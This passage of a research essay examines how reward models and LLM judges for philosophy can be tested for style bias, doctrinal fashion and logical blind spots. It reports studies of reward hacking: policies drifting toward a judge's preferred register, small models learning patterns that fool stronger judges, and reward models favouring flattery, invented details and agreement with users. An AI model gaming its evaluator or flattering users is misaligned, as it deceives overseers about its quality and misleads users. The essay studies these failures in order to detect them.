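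Except in some early cases, raters were not shown where a critique came from, but Cooper and colleagues say it was often obvious that a language model had written it. Raters who recognise a model's prose could hold it to a standard that they don't apply to people, and that standard could change over the years it takes to build a dataset. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports a study that suggests this could happen. Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years and found that, as the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they also drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. The study was small, and the stricter boundaries may have been justified.

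Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest LLM judges. This catches mistakes that she made and the judges didn't, but not biases they share, because those don't produce disagreements.

Experiments on professional philosophers give another reason for caution. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. Some scenarios concerned the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing it as a means is not. The order affected all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

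Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), also tested framing, in which the same outcomes are described in different ways, such as by the number of people saved or the number who die. Philosophers were no less affected by order and framing than other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other descriptions of the case did not reduce the effects.

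These experiments measured verdicts on moral cases, and philosophers may be steadier when they assess arguments, because they have more to check, such as whether a critique attacks a premise that the position needs. LMCA's agreement test gives this reply some support. Rechecking reduced the distance between Cooper's ratings and the group's final average from 0.123 to 0.077, so it seems to have helped in that task. The moral-case experiments apply most directly to critiques that rely on intuitions about a case, like the one about the person born without legs.

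The order of critiques could affect ratings in LMCA because raters normally see all the critiques of one position in a row. A decent objection may look weak right after a very strong one. Showing half the raters the critiques in reverse order would test for this.

The raters could also take the style tests. Each expert would see only one version of each critique, plain or polished, and an equal mix of the two overall. Suppose the difference between the two versions' ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2, an invented figure that includes disagreement between raters. By Miller's formula, 32 critiques would then be enough to detect a style effect of 0.1 about 80 percent of the time. Short items take an average of 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so the 64 ratings would take between 5 and 16 hours of expert time. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about four times as long. If the experts favoured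 the polished versions by 0.2, a trained judge with the same preference would have learned it from them, and training on more of their ratings would not remove it.

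## What happens when models are trained on the tests

Testing whether a reward model favours jargon produces pairs of essays that differ in how much jargon they use. If the model does favour jargon, training it on those pairs should weaken the preference. Afterwards, though, pairs of that kind are poor evidence about the model, because it may have learned only how to score them.

The argument about determinism and responsibility shows how this could happen. P2 makes the ability to act otherwise necessary for responsibility, and P2′ makes it sufficient. K denies responsibility if determinism is true, and K′ asserts responsibility if determinism is false. Suppose a developer takes a reward model that ignores logic and trains it on pairs in which the valid essay (P1, P2, so K) beats the broken one (P1, P2′, so K). The easiest lesson is to subtract a point wherever P2′ appears. These scores are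 invented:

| Essay | Valid? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, so K | Yes | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| P1, P2′, so K′ | Yes | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| P1, P2, so K′ | No | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| P1, P2′, so K | No | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Replacing P2 with P2′ in the original essay now lowers its score by 1.6 points, up from 0.6, but validity still has no effect on the average score, because the valid and invalid essays both average 1.95. The valid essay with P2′ and K′ now scores a point lower, even though its argument is valid. Training on all four essays would block this shortcut, but the reward model could then memorise which combinations are valid in this one debate, and only testing it on arguments about other subjects would reveal that.

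### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had found that reward models favored jargon far more often than people did, tried to correct such biases with counterfactual data augmentation. They started with the reward models' own training data, in which annotators had chosen one of two answers. For each bias, they took pairs in which neither answer showed it and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then paired the chosen answer with the rewritten one, labeling the chosen answer as better. They trained the reward models further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

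Average miscalibration, the rate at which a reward model disagrees with the human majority, fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, stayed essentially the same. The average hides large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
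| List formatting | +4.7 |

The two features that got worse were lists and flattery. Before this training, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so training against them pushed the models further from human preferences.

Such overcorrection is likely because the added feature appears only in the losing answer in the training data. This trains the model to treat jargon as a bad sign rather than to ignore it. A reward model for philosophy trained this way might give an essay a lower score for using "determinism", even where that is the exact word. One remedy, proposed here, is to add jargon to the better essay as often as to the worse one, so that jargon no longer helps predict the winner.

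Efforts to remove length bias seem to have overcorrected in the same way. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on mathematics answers, after having a language model lengthen the correct ones. DeBERTa, the oldest, scored the longer versions higher. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, scored them lower, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

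### Repairs that leave the weights alone

Several repairs from 2026 change what happens inside a reward model while it scores a text, without retraining it. Fein and colleagues corrected for length the same way they corrected for hedges, by deleting the feature's direction from the model's internal activations. In DeBERTa, this reduced the correlation between an answer's length and its score on a general benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07.

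The correction failed on agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models still favored the user's answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Deleting the direction for agreement could not lower this rate without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. Even for confidence, where the method often helped, the full correction could remove useful information. In one model, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.27 to 0.33 with a half-strength correction and fell to 0.10 at full strength. Something similar could happen with professional style in philosophy if the activations that represent technical terms also represent precision.

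Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They made 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted with headings and bold type and the other plain. They picked the ten features that responded to formatting most strongly and consistently, and set them to zero during scoring. The table shows how often six reward models, on average, preferred the correct answer:

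| Formatting of the correct answer | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the wrong answer's | 88.1 | 83.0 |
| The same | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| Worse than the wrong answer's | 46.2 | 53.5 |

The fall in the top row is acceptable because good formatting had been helping the models choose the right answer for the wrong reason. If style had no effect, all three rows would be about equal. The gap between the top and bottom rows shrank only from 42 points to 30, and when the wrong answer looked better, the models still did only slightly better than chance. Other aspects of style may explain some of the remaining gap. The repair also has to be tailored to each model. When Sun and colleagues deleted features found in one reward model from another, the second model's accuracy on identically formatted answers fell from 73.8 to 63.4 percent.

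A milder method produced smaller gains and smaller losses. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, identified neurons whose activity tracked one of five surface features, including length, bold type and exclamation marks. During scoring, they fixed those neurons, under 2 percent of the total, at their median values. In one of their two reward models, accuracy rose from 71.1 to 72.2 percent on pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, but fell from 75.6 to 74.9 percent on pairs where it had fewer paragraphs. They say it is unclear whether the method would help with other biases.

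Correcting biases one at a time may be a mistake. *HARVE* (2026) edits only the last step, where the reward model turns its activations into a score. Removing all the directions associated with reward hacking worked better than removing the style-related ones alone, which suggests that the biases interact.

### A policy that graded its own arguments

The Google DeepMind experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues shows what can happen when a policy trains on a judge's scores. A small open-weight model, Gemma-4 4B, argued 156 dilemmas from novels under five ethical frameworks and graded its own arguments, so the judge changed along with the policy. A logical solver had checked that in each dilemma, as formalised, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Without this check, the policy could have scored well by proposing an easy compromise.

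The researchers then tested the policy on moral questions from outside the training set. They also tried the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt:

| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Untrained, with four examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reordered | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Sides with whichever party tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
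| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | Not tested |

The policy improved a great deal on an invariance test that reorders the options, without training on the test's questions. But its tendency to side with the narrator (moral sycophancy) barely changed, and it got worse on the other two measures. A tester who ran only the reordering test would have concluded that training had improved the model's moral judgement. The worked examples made verdicts even steadier, but they also made the model far more likely to accept whatever framing the user supplied.

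De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this happens because a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach one, and the easiest premise to build a verdict on is the one already in the prompt. The policy itself graded the replies for framing, which is a weakness, but a larger model that took no part in the training also found an increase. The two graders flagged 5.2 and 54.3 percent of the untrained model's replies, so only the direction of the change is trustworthy.

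The wording changed in the direction the judge rewarded. Among the stylistic features that shifted in every training run, "must" and "should" were the most strongly linked to reward, and they became 24 to 49 percent more frequent, depending on the framework. An early Kantian answer to a dilemma about an execution said that a person has unconditional worth because a person is a rational agent. A later answer to the same dilemma gave an instruction instead of a reason, saying that "we must" move beyond sentiment and cost-benefit reasoning and turn to Kant's categorical imperative.

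The researchers call this a register (a way of speaking suited to a purpose, here delivering verdicts) rather than a doctrine, because the assigned framework explained at most 15 percent of the variation in the size of the changes. There were exceptions, such as "can", "may" and "might", which became 13 percent less common under the Kantian framework but more common under the other four.

That is a fair description of what changed, but it is weak evidence that the judge did not favour any doctrine. The judge only compared answers to the same prompt, so Kantian answers were compared with Kantian answers and utilitarian ones with utilitarian ones. Even a strong bias toward utilitarianism could not have shown up in these comparisons. To test whether the judge favours fashionable doctrines, a developer would have to have it compare answers from different schools.

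The experiment with one small model shows that a policy can become more consistent without judging better. The pattern also appeared in two further runs, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that trained the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. The experiment can't show how common the pattern is, because the researchers ran each version only once, at one model size. They also never trained against a separate, fixed judge, so the new register might be specific to models that grade themselves. A larger judge might not have prevented the pattern. On human-written arguments, a model several times the size left far fewer pairs undecided (10.7 percent, against 33.5), but when it decided, it agreed with people only slightly more often (80.4 percent, against 78.5).

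### Keeping whole families of edits out of training

Developers usually test a model on examples they kept out of its training data. For style and logic tests, a random selection of examples isn't enough. If half of the jargon rewrites go into training and half into the test, the reward model can pass by recognising what jargon rewrites look like. A stricter proposal is to hold out entire families of edits, where a family contains all the edits that change the same thing in the same way. One possible division is:

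| | Used for training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Style edits | Jargon, hedges | Citations, famous names, philosophical schools |
| Logic edits | Swapping necessary and sufficient conditions | Deleted premises, equivocation |
| Subjects | Free will | Apologies, personal identity |

If training cuts the average style effect from 0.6 to 0.1 on the families of edits used in training, but only from 0.6 to 0.5 on the others, then a fifth of the improvement has carried over, and the reward model has mostly learned to handle those particular edits. With few families available, a developer can train several copies of the reward model, leave a different family out each time, and average the results on the omitted families. Once a developer uses a held-out test, such as the citation test, to choose between repairs, it becomes part of the training process, so at least one family should go unused until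 the end.

No published study seems to have run this test. The closest is a debiasing experiment by He and colleagues. They trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices and used its explanations to find suspicious preferences, rather than starting from a fixed list of biases. One of the six they found was for a "polished prestige style", which makes similar content sound more expert. They added such features to rejected answers, retrained three reward models, and tested them on separate benchmarks. As a control, which many studies of this kind lack, they also retrained copies on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

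Training with data that targeted the discovered biases raised one reward model's accuracy from 70.2 to 77.8 percent on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of tricks that fool reward models. Training on ordinary data alone raised it to 74.8 percent, so more than half of the gain did not depend on targeting those biases. The targeted data did better than the ordinary data overall for all three reward models, but never in the benchmark's style category, which is the most relevant one here.

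### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Holding out families protects only against faults that somebody has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search for others. It works like this:

1. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and suggests features that might be raising the score.
2. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible.
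3. The reward model scores both versions, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, says which it prefers.
4. The program keeps the features that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, asks for variations on them, and repeats the process.

A search for biases in a leading reward model from Skywork covered 20 topics. After a first round of checks, 17 candidate biases in seven topics remained, and ten of them held up on new prompts with three different rewriting models. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search first tried typing errors, which lowered scores, then repeated words, which lowered them further, and then extra spaces, which raised them. The reward model also gave higher scores to invented details about events that never happened.

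One topic, questions about the model's own consciousness, is close to philosophy. On these questions, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that briefly explained technical terms in brackets, and to responses in which the model claimed to be learning continuously. The search also identified a possible preference for the vocabulary of cognitive psychology, but it was not statistically significant in the final test.

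Preferences can be specific to a topic. The same reward model showed no preference for lists across a broad mix of prompts, but added 2.3 points for them when users asked for a how-to guide. A search on general chatbot questions could therefore miss a bias that appears only in essays on ethics. When Wang and colleagues planted biases themselves, they found that the search can also miss features that are very rare or nearly universal in the sampled answers. If every sampled essay sounds like a journal article, the search is unlikely to reveal that the reward model favors that style. Including student essays and essays from other periods and traditions should help.

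A more serious obstacle is the definition of a bias as a feature that the reward model favors and the LLM judge disfavors. This definition works for triple spaces, but if both models have learned to favor fashionable philosophy, the search will discard the features it should report. A developer could instead stop using the judge to filter features and send every feature that raises the score to specialists from several schools of philosophy, who would decide whether it makes an argument better.

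### Testing again after the policy has trained

Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never exploit a bias such as triple spacing, because it would hardly ever write that way. Training also produces texts unlike those used to test the reward model. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' judge compared human-written arguments, its overall preference agreed most often with its preference on rhetoric. When it compared the policy's own arguments, its overall preference agreed least with rhetoric and most with how well the arguments dealt with the issue and with objections. Good results on published essays may therefore be weak evidence of how a reward model treats the essays that a policy learns to write for it.

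Drift can also continue despite a safeguard meant to stop it. The same researchers penalised answers that were longer than others to the same prompt. The average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words, because this kind of penalty has no effect when all the answers get longer together. Comparing the policy's essays only with one another would hide an increasing use of "must" in the same way.

A proposed routine for philosophy has four parts:

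- Save essays that the policy wrote before training and at several points during it, all on the same questions.
- Repeat the style and logic tests on these essays, using the reward model that trained the policy.
- Count words and constructions in the early and late essays. Any feature that has become much more common, and that goes with higher scores, is a candidate for a new style test.
- Have philosophers compare early and late essays without knowing which is which.

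If the reward model's scores keep rising but the philosophers see no improvement in the essays, the policy has probably found a weakness in the reward model. A stronger LLM judge cannot safely replace the philosophers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B, with enough training against judges that reason before they score, can find patterns that mislead much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. If the policy has learned a style the philosophers admire, that style can mislead them too, so some of them should compare bare lists of the essays' premises and conclusions.

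## Whether these tests can reveal fashion-tracking

Suppose a tester has run enough pairs to say whether a reward model's style effect and validity effect are each real or negligible. There are four possible results:

| Does style raise the score? | Does a broken argument lower it? | What the result supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Presentation affects the score and logic doesn't | The model is too weak to follow arguments, or the better style is also clearer |
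| Yes | Yes | The model responds to the argument but also adds points for wording | The better style is clearer, or some rewrites changed the argument |
| No | No | Something other than logic and the tested wording drives the scores, such as topic or doctrine | The test is faulty |
| No | Yes | The model detects the tested fallacies and ignores the tested features of style | It may still favour popular doctrines or untested features of style |

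The first result fits fashion-tracking best, but doesn't prove it. A reward model that adds points for triple spaces between words is sensitive to style, but triple spaces aren't fashionable in philosophy. To show that a model follows fashion, a tester also has to show that it gives higher scores to what the profession admires now. One proposal is to rewrite the same argument in the styles of a current journal and a journal from 1910, and have readers confirm that both versions are equally easy to follow. A model that adds points only for the current style is following fashion in wording. If it adds points for both, it may just be rewarding formal prose.

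### What "without ground truth" leaves out

The tests need no answers to questions such as whether people have free will, but they do need other facts.

Logic supplies one kind. Philosophers disagree about logic too, but this rarely matters for short arguments. Intuitionists, for instance, reject some classical proofs, but they accept every step from P1 and P2 to K in the argument about determinism and responsibility. They also agree that the broken versions are invalid, because every inference that is valid in intuitionistic logic is also valid in classical logic.

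Readers who check whether a style rewrite kept the argument make mistakes. Suppose 18 percent of plain-language rewrites lose a distinction worth 0.5 points, and the readers miss them all. That is about the failure rate Wu and colleagues found for reworded scientific claims. A perfect reward model would then appear to prefer jargon by an average of 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 points, almost as much as the 0.1 that a tester might treat as negligible.

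The tests also rely on the value judgements that an invalid argument is worse than a valid one and that style alone shouldn't change a score. Few philosophers would dispute the first, at least when the author presents the argument as a proof, but the second is more controversial.

### Reasons a failure may be a false alarm

A polished essay may deserve a higher score because it is easier to follow. Cooper and colleagues had their raters score clarity partly because of what AI debate researchers call obfuscated arguments, which are too tangled for a judge to find the flaw. A reward model that gave clear and tangled versions the same score would encourage a policy to write arguments whose mistakes are hard to find.

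A tester can check whether clarity explains a style effect by giving each version to a different group of readers and asking them which premises each step depends on. If both groups do equally well, clarity probably doesn't explain a gap in the scores. If readers of the polished version do better, some of the gap is justified, though there is no agreed way to work out how much.

**Style may be part of the content.** In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that a text's form expresses claims of its own. On her view, some truths about how to live can be fully stated only in the form of a novel like Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*. One such truth is how much depends on noticing the details of a particular person's situation. A treatise that recommended this attention to particulars in an abstract style would undercut its own message.

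If Nussbaum is right, the style test doesn't suit every philosophical text, because some can't be restyled without changing their meaning. Turning a scene from James into numbered premises would remove some of its meaning, and a good reward model should lower the score. The determinism argument is a much easier case, since Nussbaum's view gives no reason to think that replacing "determinism" with an accepted definition loses an insight about human life.

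**Prestige can be evidence.** Suppose half of all essays are good, and that technical terms appear in 60 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the poor ones. A reader who can't assess the argument and sees technical terms should raise the probability that the essay is good from 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 67 percent

Without technical terms, the probability falls to about 36 percent. A reward model that added points for jargon could be making this inference correctly.

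The defence has two weaknesses, so favouring jargon is still a fault in a reward model, even though it is reasonable in someone browsing a journal. First, once a reader has checked the argument and found a gap, jargon is no longer evidence that the argument is sound, so prestige excuses a style effect only to the extent that the model can't check for itself. Second, the inference stops working during training if the policy learns to put technical terms in every essay, good or bad. Both rates then become 100 percent, and the calculation gives 50 percent again. Jargon no longer indicates quality, but the reward model keeps adding points for it.

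**A model may miss a fallacy because it reasons poorly**, regardless of which views are fashionable in philosophy. Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs may be an example. A tester can put the same logical error into arguments about train timetables, where philosophical fashion has no influence. If the model misses the error there too, poor reasoning is the simpler explanation. If it catches the error in timetables but misses it in essays on free will, something about the philosophy essays is causing the miss. That might be fashion, but it might also be long sentences and abstract nouns, so the timetable arguments should be written in equally dense prose.

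A reward model can also be both weak at following arguments and prone to tracking fashion. If it can't follow an argument, it has to base its scores on something else, and professional style is one of the things it can detect.

### How a model that follows fashion can pass

A reward model that favours popular doctrines can get exactly the same results as one that rewards good philosophy. Let v(x) be 1 if essay x is valid and 0 if it isn't, let i(x) measure its insight, and let p(x) measure how popular its doctrine is. Two reward models score essays as follows:

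A(x) = v(x) + i(x)

F(x) = v(x) + p(x)

Model A rewards validity and insight, and Model F rewards validity and popularity.

In the style test, both versions of an essay have the same argument, so v, i and p don't change and both models have a style effect of zero.

For the logic test, suppose an essay's popularity is an amount for its second premise (P2 or P2′) plus an amount for its conclusion (K or K′). The balanced design then gives Model F a validity effect of

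V = ½[1 + p(P2) + p(K) + 1 + p(P2′) + p(K′)] − ½[p(P2) + p(K′) + p(P2′) + p(K)] = 1

The popularity terms cancel for Model F, and replacing p with i gives the same result for Model A. Both models therefore have a style effect of 0 and a validity effect of 1, and polish doesn't alter how much either model penalises a fallacy. No pass mark based on these numbers could accept Model A and reject Model F.

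In training, however, the two models would reward very different essays. These ratings are invented:

| Essay | Validity | Insight | Popularity | Model A | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack on compatibilism | 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Routine defence of compatibilism | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a gap of 1.2 into a 77 percent chance of being preferred, which Model A gives to the original attack and Model F gives to the routine defence.

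Any reward model that passes these tests would still pass if it also added a bonus that was equal for all versions of an essay, such as one for the essay's topic or tradition. The bonus wouldn't change the differences between the versions' scores, and the tests measure only those differences, so more essays or more careful rewrites wouldn't reveal it. Good results can rule out that the model follows fashions in wording, for the features the tester varied, but not that it follows fashions in doctrine.

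Such a bias could easily enter the training data. When an argument depended on readers' intuitions, Cooper and colleagues tried to consider what other people would find intuitive as well as what they themselves did. That seems fair to readers, but it also lets widely shared intuitions raise a rating. The researchers also worried that safety training might make language models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, though their ranking of models gave no sign that more capable models had become worse judges.

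### Valid arguments for rival conclusions

To find a bias towards a doctrine, a tester has to change the doctrine. The free will debate offers a convenient way to do this, because these three claims can't all be true:

1. Determinism is true.
2. Someone is morally responsible.
3. If determinism is true, no one is morally responsible.

Any two of them therefore imply that the remaining one is false, which gives three valid arguments for three rival positions:

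| Premises | Conclusion | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Claims 1 and 3 | No one is morally responsible | Scepticism about responsibility |
| Claims 2 and 3 | Determinism is false | Libertarianism, roughly |
| Claims 1 and 2 | Claim 3 is false | Compatibilism, roughly |

The proposed test puts each argument into an essay of the same length, vocabulary and structure, and compares the scores. If they rise with the share of philosophers who hold each position, the model may be tracking doctrine. In the 2020 survey, compatibilism was by far the most popular of the three and scepticism the least. (The survey question was about free will rather than responsibility, so the match is rough.)

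The arguments are equally valid but not equally sound. At least one of the three claims is false, so at least two of the arguments have a false premise. If a reward model scores the compatibilist essay highest, the score might reflect good reasons to think claim 3 is the false one, but there is no answer key for checking whether it does.

In a second version of the test, each essay avoids taking a side by asserting only a conditional, such as "If determinism is true, and if determinism rules out responsibility, then no one is responsible." The other two essays each start from a different pair of the three claims and conclude that the remaining one is false. All three conditionals are certain, and each amounts to saying that the three claims can't all be true. Doubts about the premises can't justify different scores, so a score gap that matched the popularity of the positions would be good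 evidence of bias. Finding no gap would be weak evidence against bias, because an essay that defends no position gives a biased model little to reward.

The tester could also keep the essays that take sides and have specialists match them for quality. Half the panel would be compatibilists and half their opponents, and the tester would use only pairs that both halves rated as equally strong. This assumes that opponents can agree on how strong an argument is, as Cooper and colleagues' raters largely did. It also assumes that the panel includes people who hold the relevant opposing views. If nearly all philosophers undervalue some position, a panel of philosophers will match its best arguments with mediocre arguments for its rivals, and the reward model will look fair.

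### Comparing scores with surveys

Fashions change, so a tester could also check whether a reward model's preferences follow changes in opinion. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, up from 30 questions in 2009. For each question in both surveys, the tester could measure how many points the model adds for one answer over its rivals, then fit

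bonus = a + b × (support in 2009) + c × (change in support since 2009)

If b and c are equal and positive, the bonus depends only on support in 2020, so the model favours whatever is popular now. If b is positive and c is zero, it favours doctrines that were already popular in 2009, regardless of later changes. If c is larger than b, the model favours doctrines that are gaining support, which is what people usually mean by fashion.

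With at most 30 questions, the estimates would be rough. A simple correlation across 30 questions must be at least about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Many of the changes are probably also small, like the rise in support for compatibilism.

The method also assumes that opinion changed for reasons unrelated to merit. Philosophers may instead have found better arguments, which a good reward model's scores should reflect. One critique in Cooper and colleagues' dataset shows how hard it is to tell progress from fashion. The position text argues that selecting an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. Many people find that view intuitive, but philosophers have found serious problems with it. The critique looks fairly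 strong unless the rater takes those problems into account. If its ratings fell over twenty years because more raters did so, the survey method would misclassify progress as a change of fashion.

Surveys of philosophers also cannot settle which doctrines deserve a bonus. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, their article on the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that philosophers' views are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

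Comparing professions would avoid the problem of progress over time. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) uses a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated their agreement with statements about science from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers had a language model impersonate each participant and compared its answers with the real ones. A tester could have a reward model score short defences of the same statements and check whether its scores match the philosophers' ratings more closely than the physicists'. A closer match would suggest that the model has absorbed the profession's views, though it could also arise because philosophers of science are better judges of these questions.

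### Consistency checks

Logic can test a model's beliefs as well as its reading of an essay. ACCoRD, one of the benchmarks in Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index, asks one copy of a model for the probability of a claim A and another copy for the probability of "A and B", which shouldn't be higher. Models wrote all of the dataset's nearly 14,000 constraints of this kind, which fall into 18 types. The researchers checked and approved 567, and only those count towards the index. They treat inconsistency on a set of questions as good evidence that people can't, by default, trust the model's reasoning about those questions.

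ACCoRD could catch a crude follower of fashion. Imagine a profession divided into three equal groups:

| Group | P1 | P2 | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatibilists | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Compatibilists persuaded by Frankfurt | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Classical compatibilists | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The majority view is inconsistent even though every group's view is consistent. Two-thirds accept P1, two-thirds accept P2, and two-thirds reject K, which follows from P1 and P2. A model that adopted the majority view on each question might assign a probability of 0.9 to each premise and 0.1 to K. But if each premise has a 0.1 chance of being false, K must have a probability of at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a consistency check would expose the model.

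A slightly subtler follower, which reports the share of philosophers who accept each claim, would pass. Those shares are 0.67 for each premise and 0.33 for K, so the minimum for K is now 1 − 0.33 − 0.33, or about 0.33, and the model meets it. If individual philosophers are consistent, a model that copies the survey percentages will be consistent too, even though its answers are based only on popularity. For example, anyone with consistent views who accepts "A and B" also accepts A, so the share who accept A can't be smaller than the share who accept "A and B".

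An inconsistent model isn't necessarily following fashion either. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that language models often fail tests of probabilistic consistency, especially tests involving negation, and that larger models don't always do better. The researchers warn against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners overall.

ACCoRD tests models that can state probabilities or preferences, such as LLM judges, but it is hard to apply to the usual reward model, which outputs only a score. These scores can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because numbers always have an order. The nearest equivalent for these models is to check that logically equivalent essays get equal scores, which repeats the style test.

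*Position* (2026) proposes training objectives that directly reward a language model for consistent answers, where consistency can mean equivalence, entailment or agreement about facts. This may well improve models, but passing a consistency check would then be weaker evidence of any other quality. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the policy's verdicts became more consistent without becoming better.

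### Should plausibility be the target or the test?

Every test for fashion in doctrine eventually relies on what seems plausible to somebody. In the comments on *The Cognitive Theoretic Model of the Universe*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an unusually obscure metaphysical system, one commenter imagined people struggling to evaluate elaborate philosophical theories from a superintelligent AI. The commenter opposed training AIs to give answers that sound plausible, because this would make it even harder to tell whether the AI was any good at philosophy.

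Another commenter replied that nothing else is available. Training an AI to pass consistency checks, for example, only rewards "a particular notion" of plausibility. When people think, they likewise keep the ideas that seem good to them.

The first commenter answered that people who start out confused can take different paths and come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, such as analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy. Training for plausibility would therefore give little assurance of reaching the truth. The commenter suggested instead training the AI in some other way, having an independent reason to expect it to be competent, and using plausibility only to detect errors.

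Plausibility is evidence of quality as long as good essays are more likely to seem plausible than bad ones, and training a policy to write essays that seem plausible will reduce that difference. Likewise, the style and logic tests are most informative about a reward model that nobody has trained to pass them. Using a test only to reject bad models doesn't remove the problem completely, since a developer who tries a hundred reward models and keeps the one that passes has also selected for passing. But choosing among a hundred finished models selects for passing much less strongly than adjusting one model's weights thousands of times to improve its result.

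Finding an independent reason to expect competence is harder. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes Carl Shulman's proposal. Developers would build many superintelligent AIs that form beliefs in different ways, find out which are best at questions with checkable answers, and ask those AIs the philosophical questions. The proposal assumes that the reasoning methods that work best on checkable questions also work best in philosophy.

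Cooper and colleagues' 2025 results give mixed support to that assumption. Models that were more capable in general were also better at judging arguments. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess was that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill didn't transfer to judging arguments. Those models are now old, and newer ones may differ.

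A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter pointed out that, besides looking at test results, people can ask whether the basic norms an AI follows in philosophy are plausible in themselves. Plausibility then matters again, but for judging methods. People may find it easier to agree that an argument shouldn't gain from a famous name than to agree about free will, and the style and logic tests depend on this easier agreement about methods.

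People's philosophical views depend on the path they took to reach them, and how worrying this is depends on what philosophy is for. If there is a truth about ethics that doesn't depend on anyone's reflection, then at least some of the people who reach incompatible views are wrong, and their sense of plausibility has misled them. If the aim is instead to find what people would endorse on reflection, as it is for Carlsmith, different people might endorse different philosophies. He compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to that of whose wishes an AI should follow. On that view, a reward model that favoured one tradition could be doing what its owners would want after reflection.
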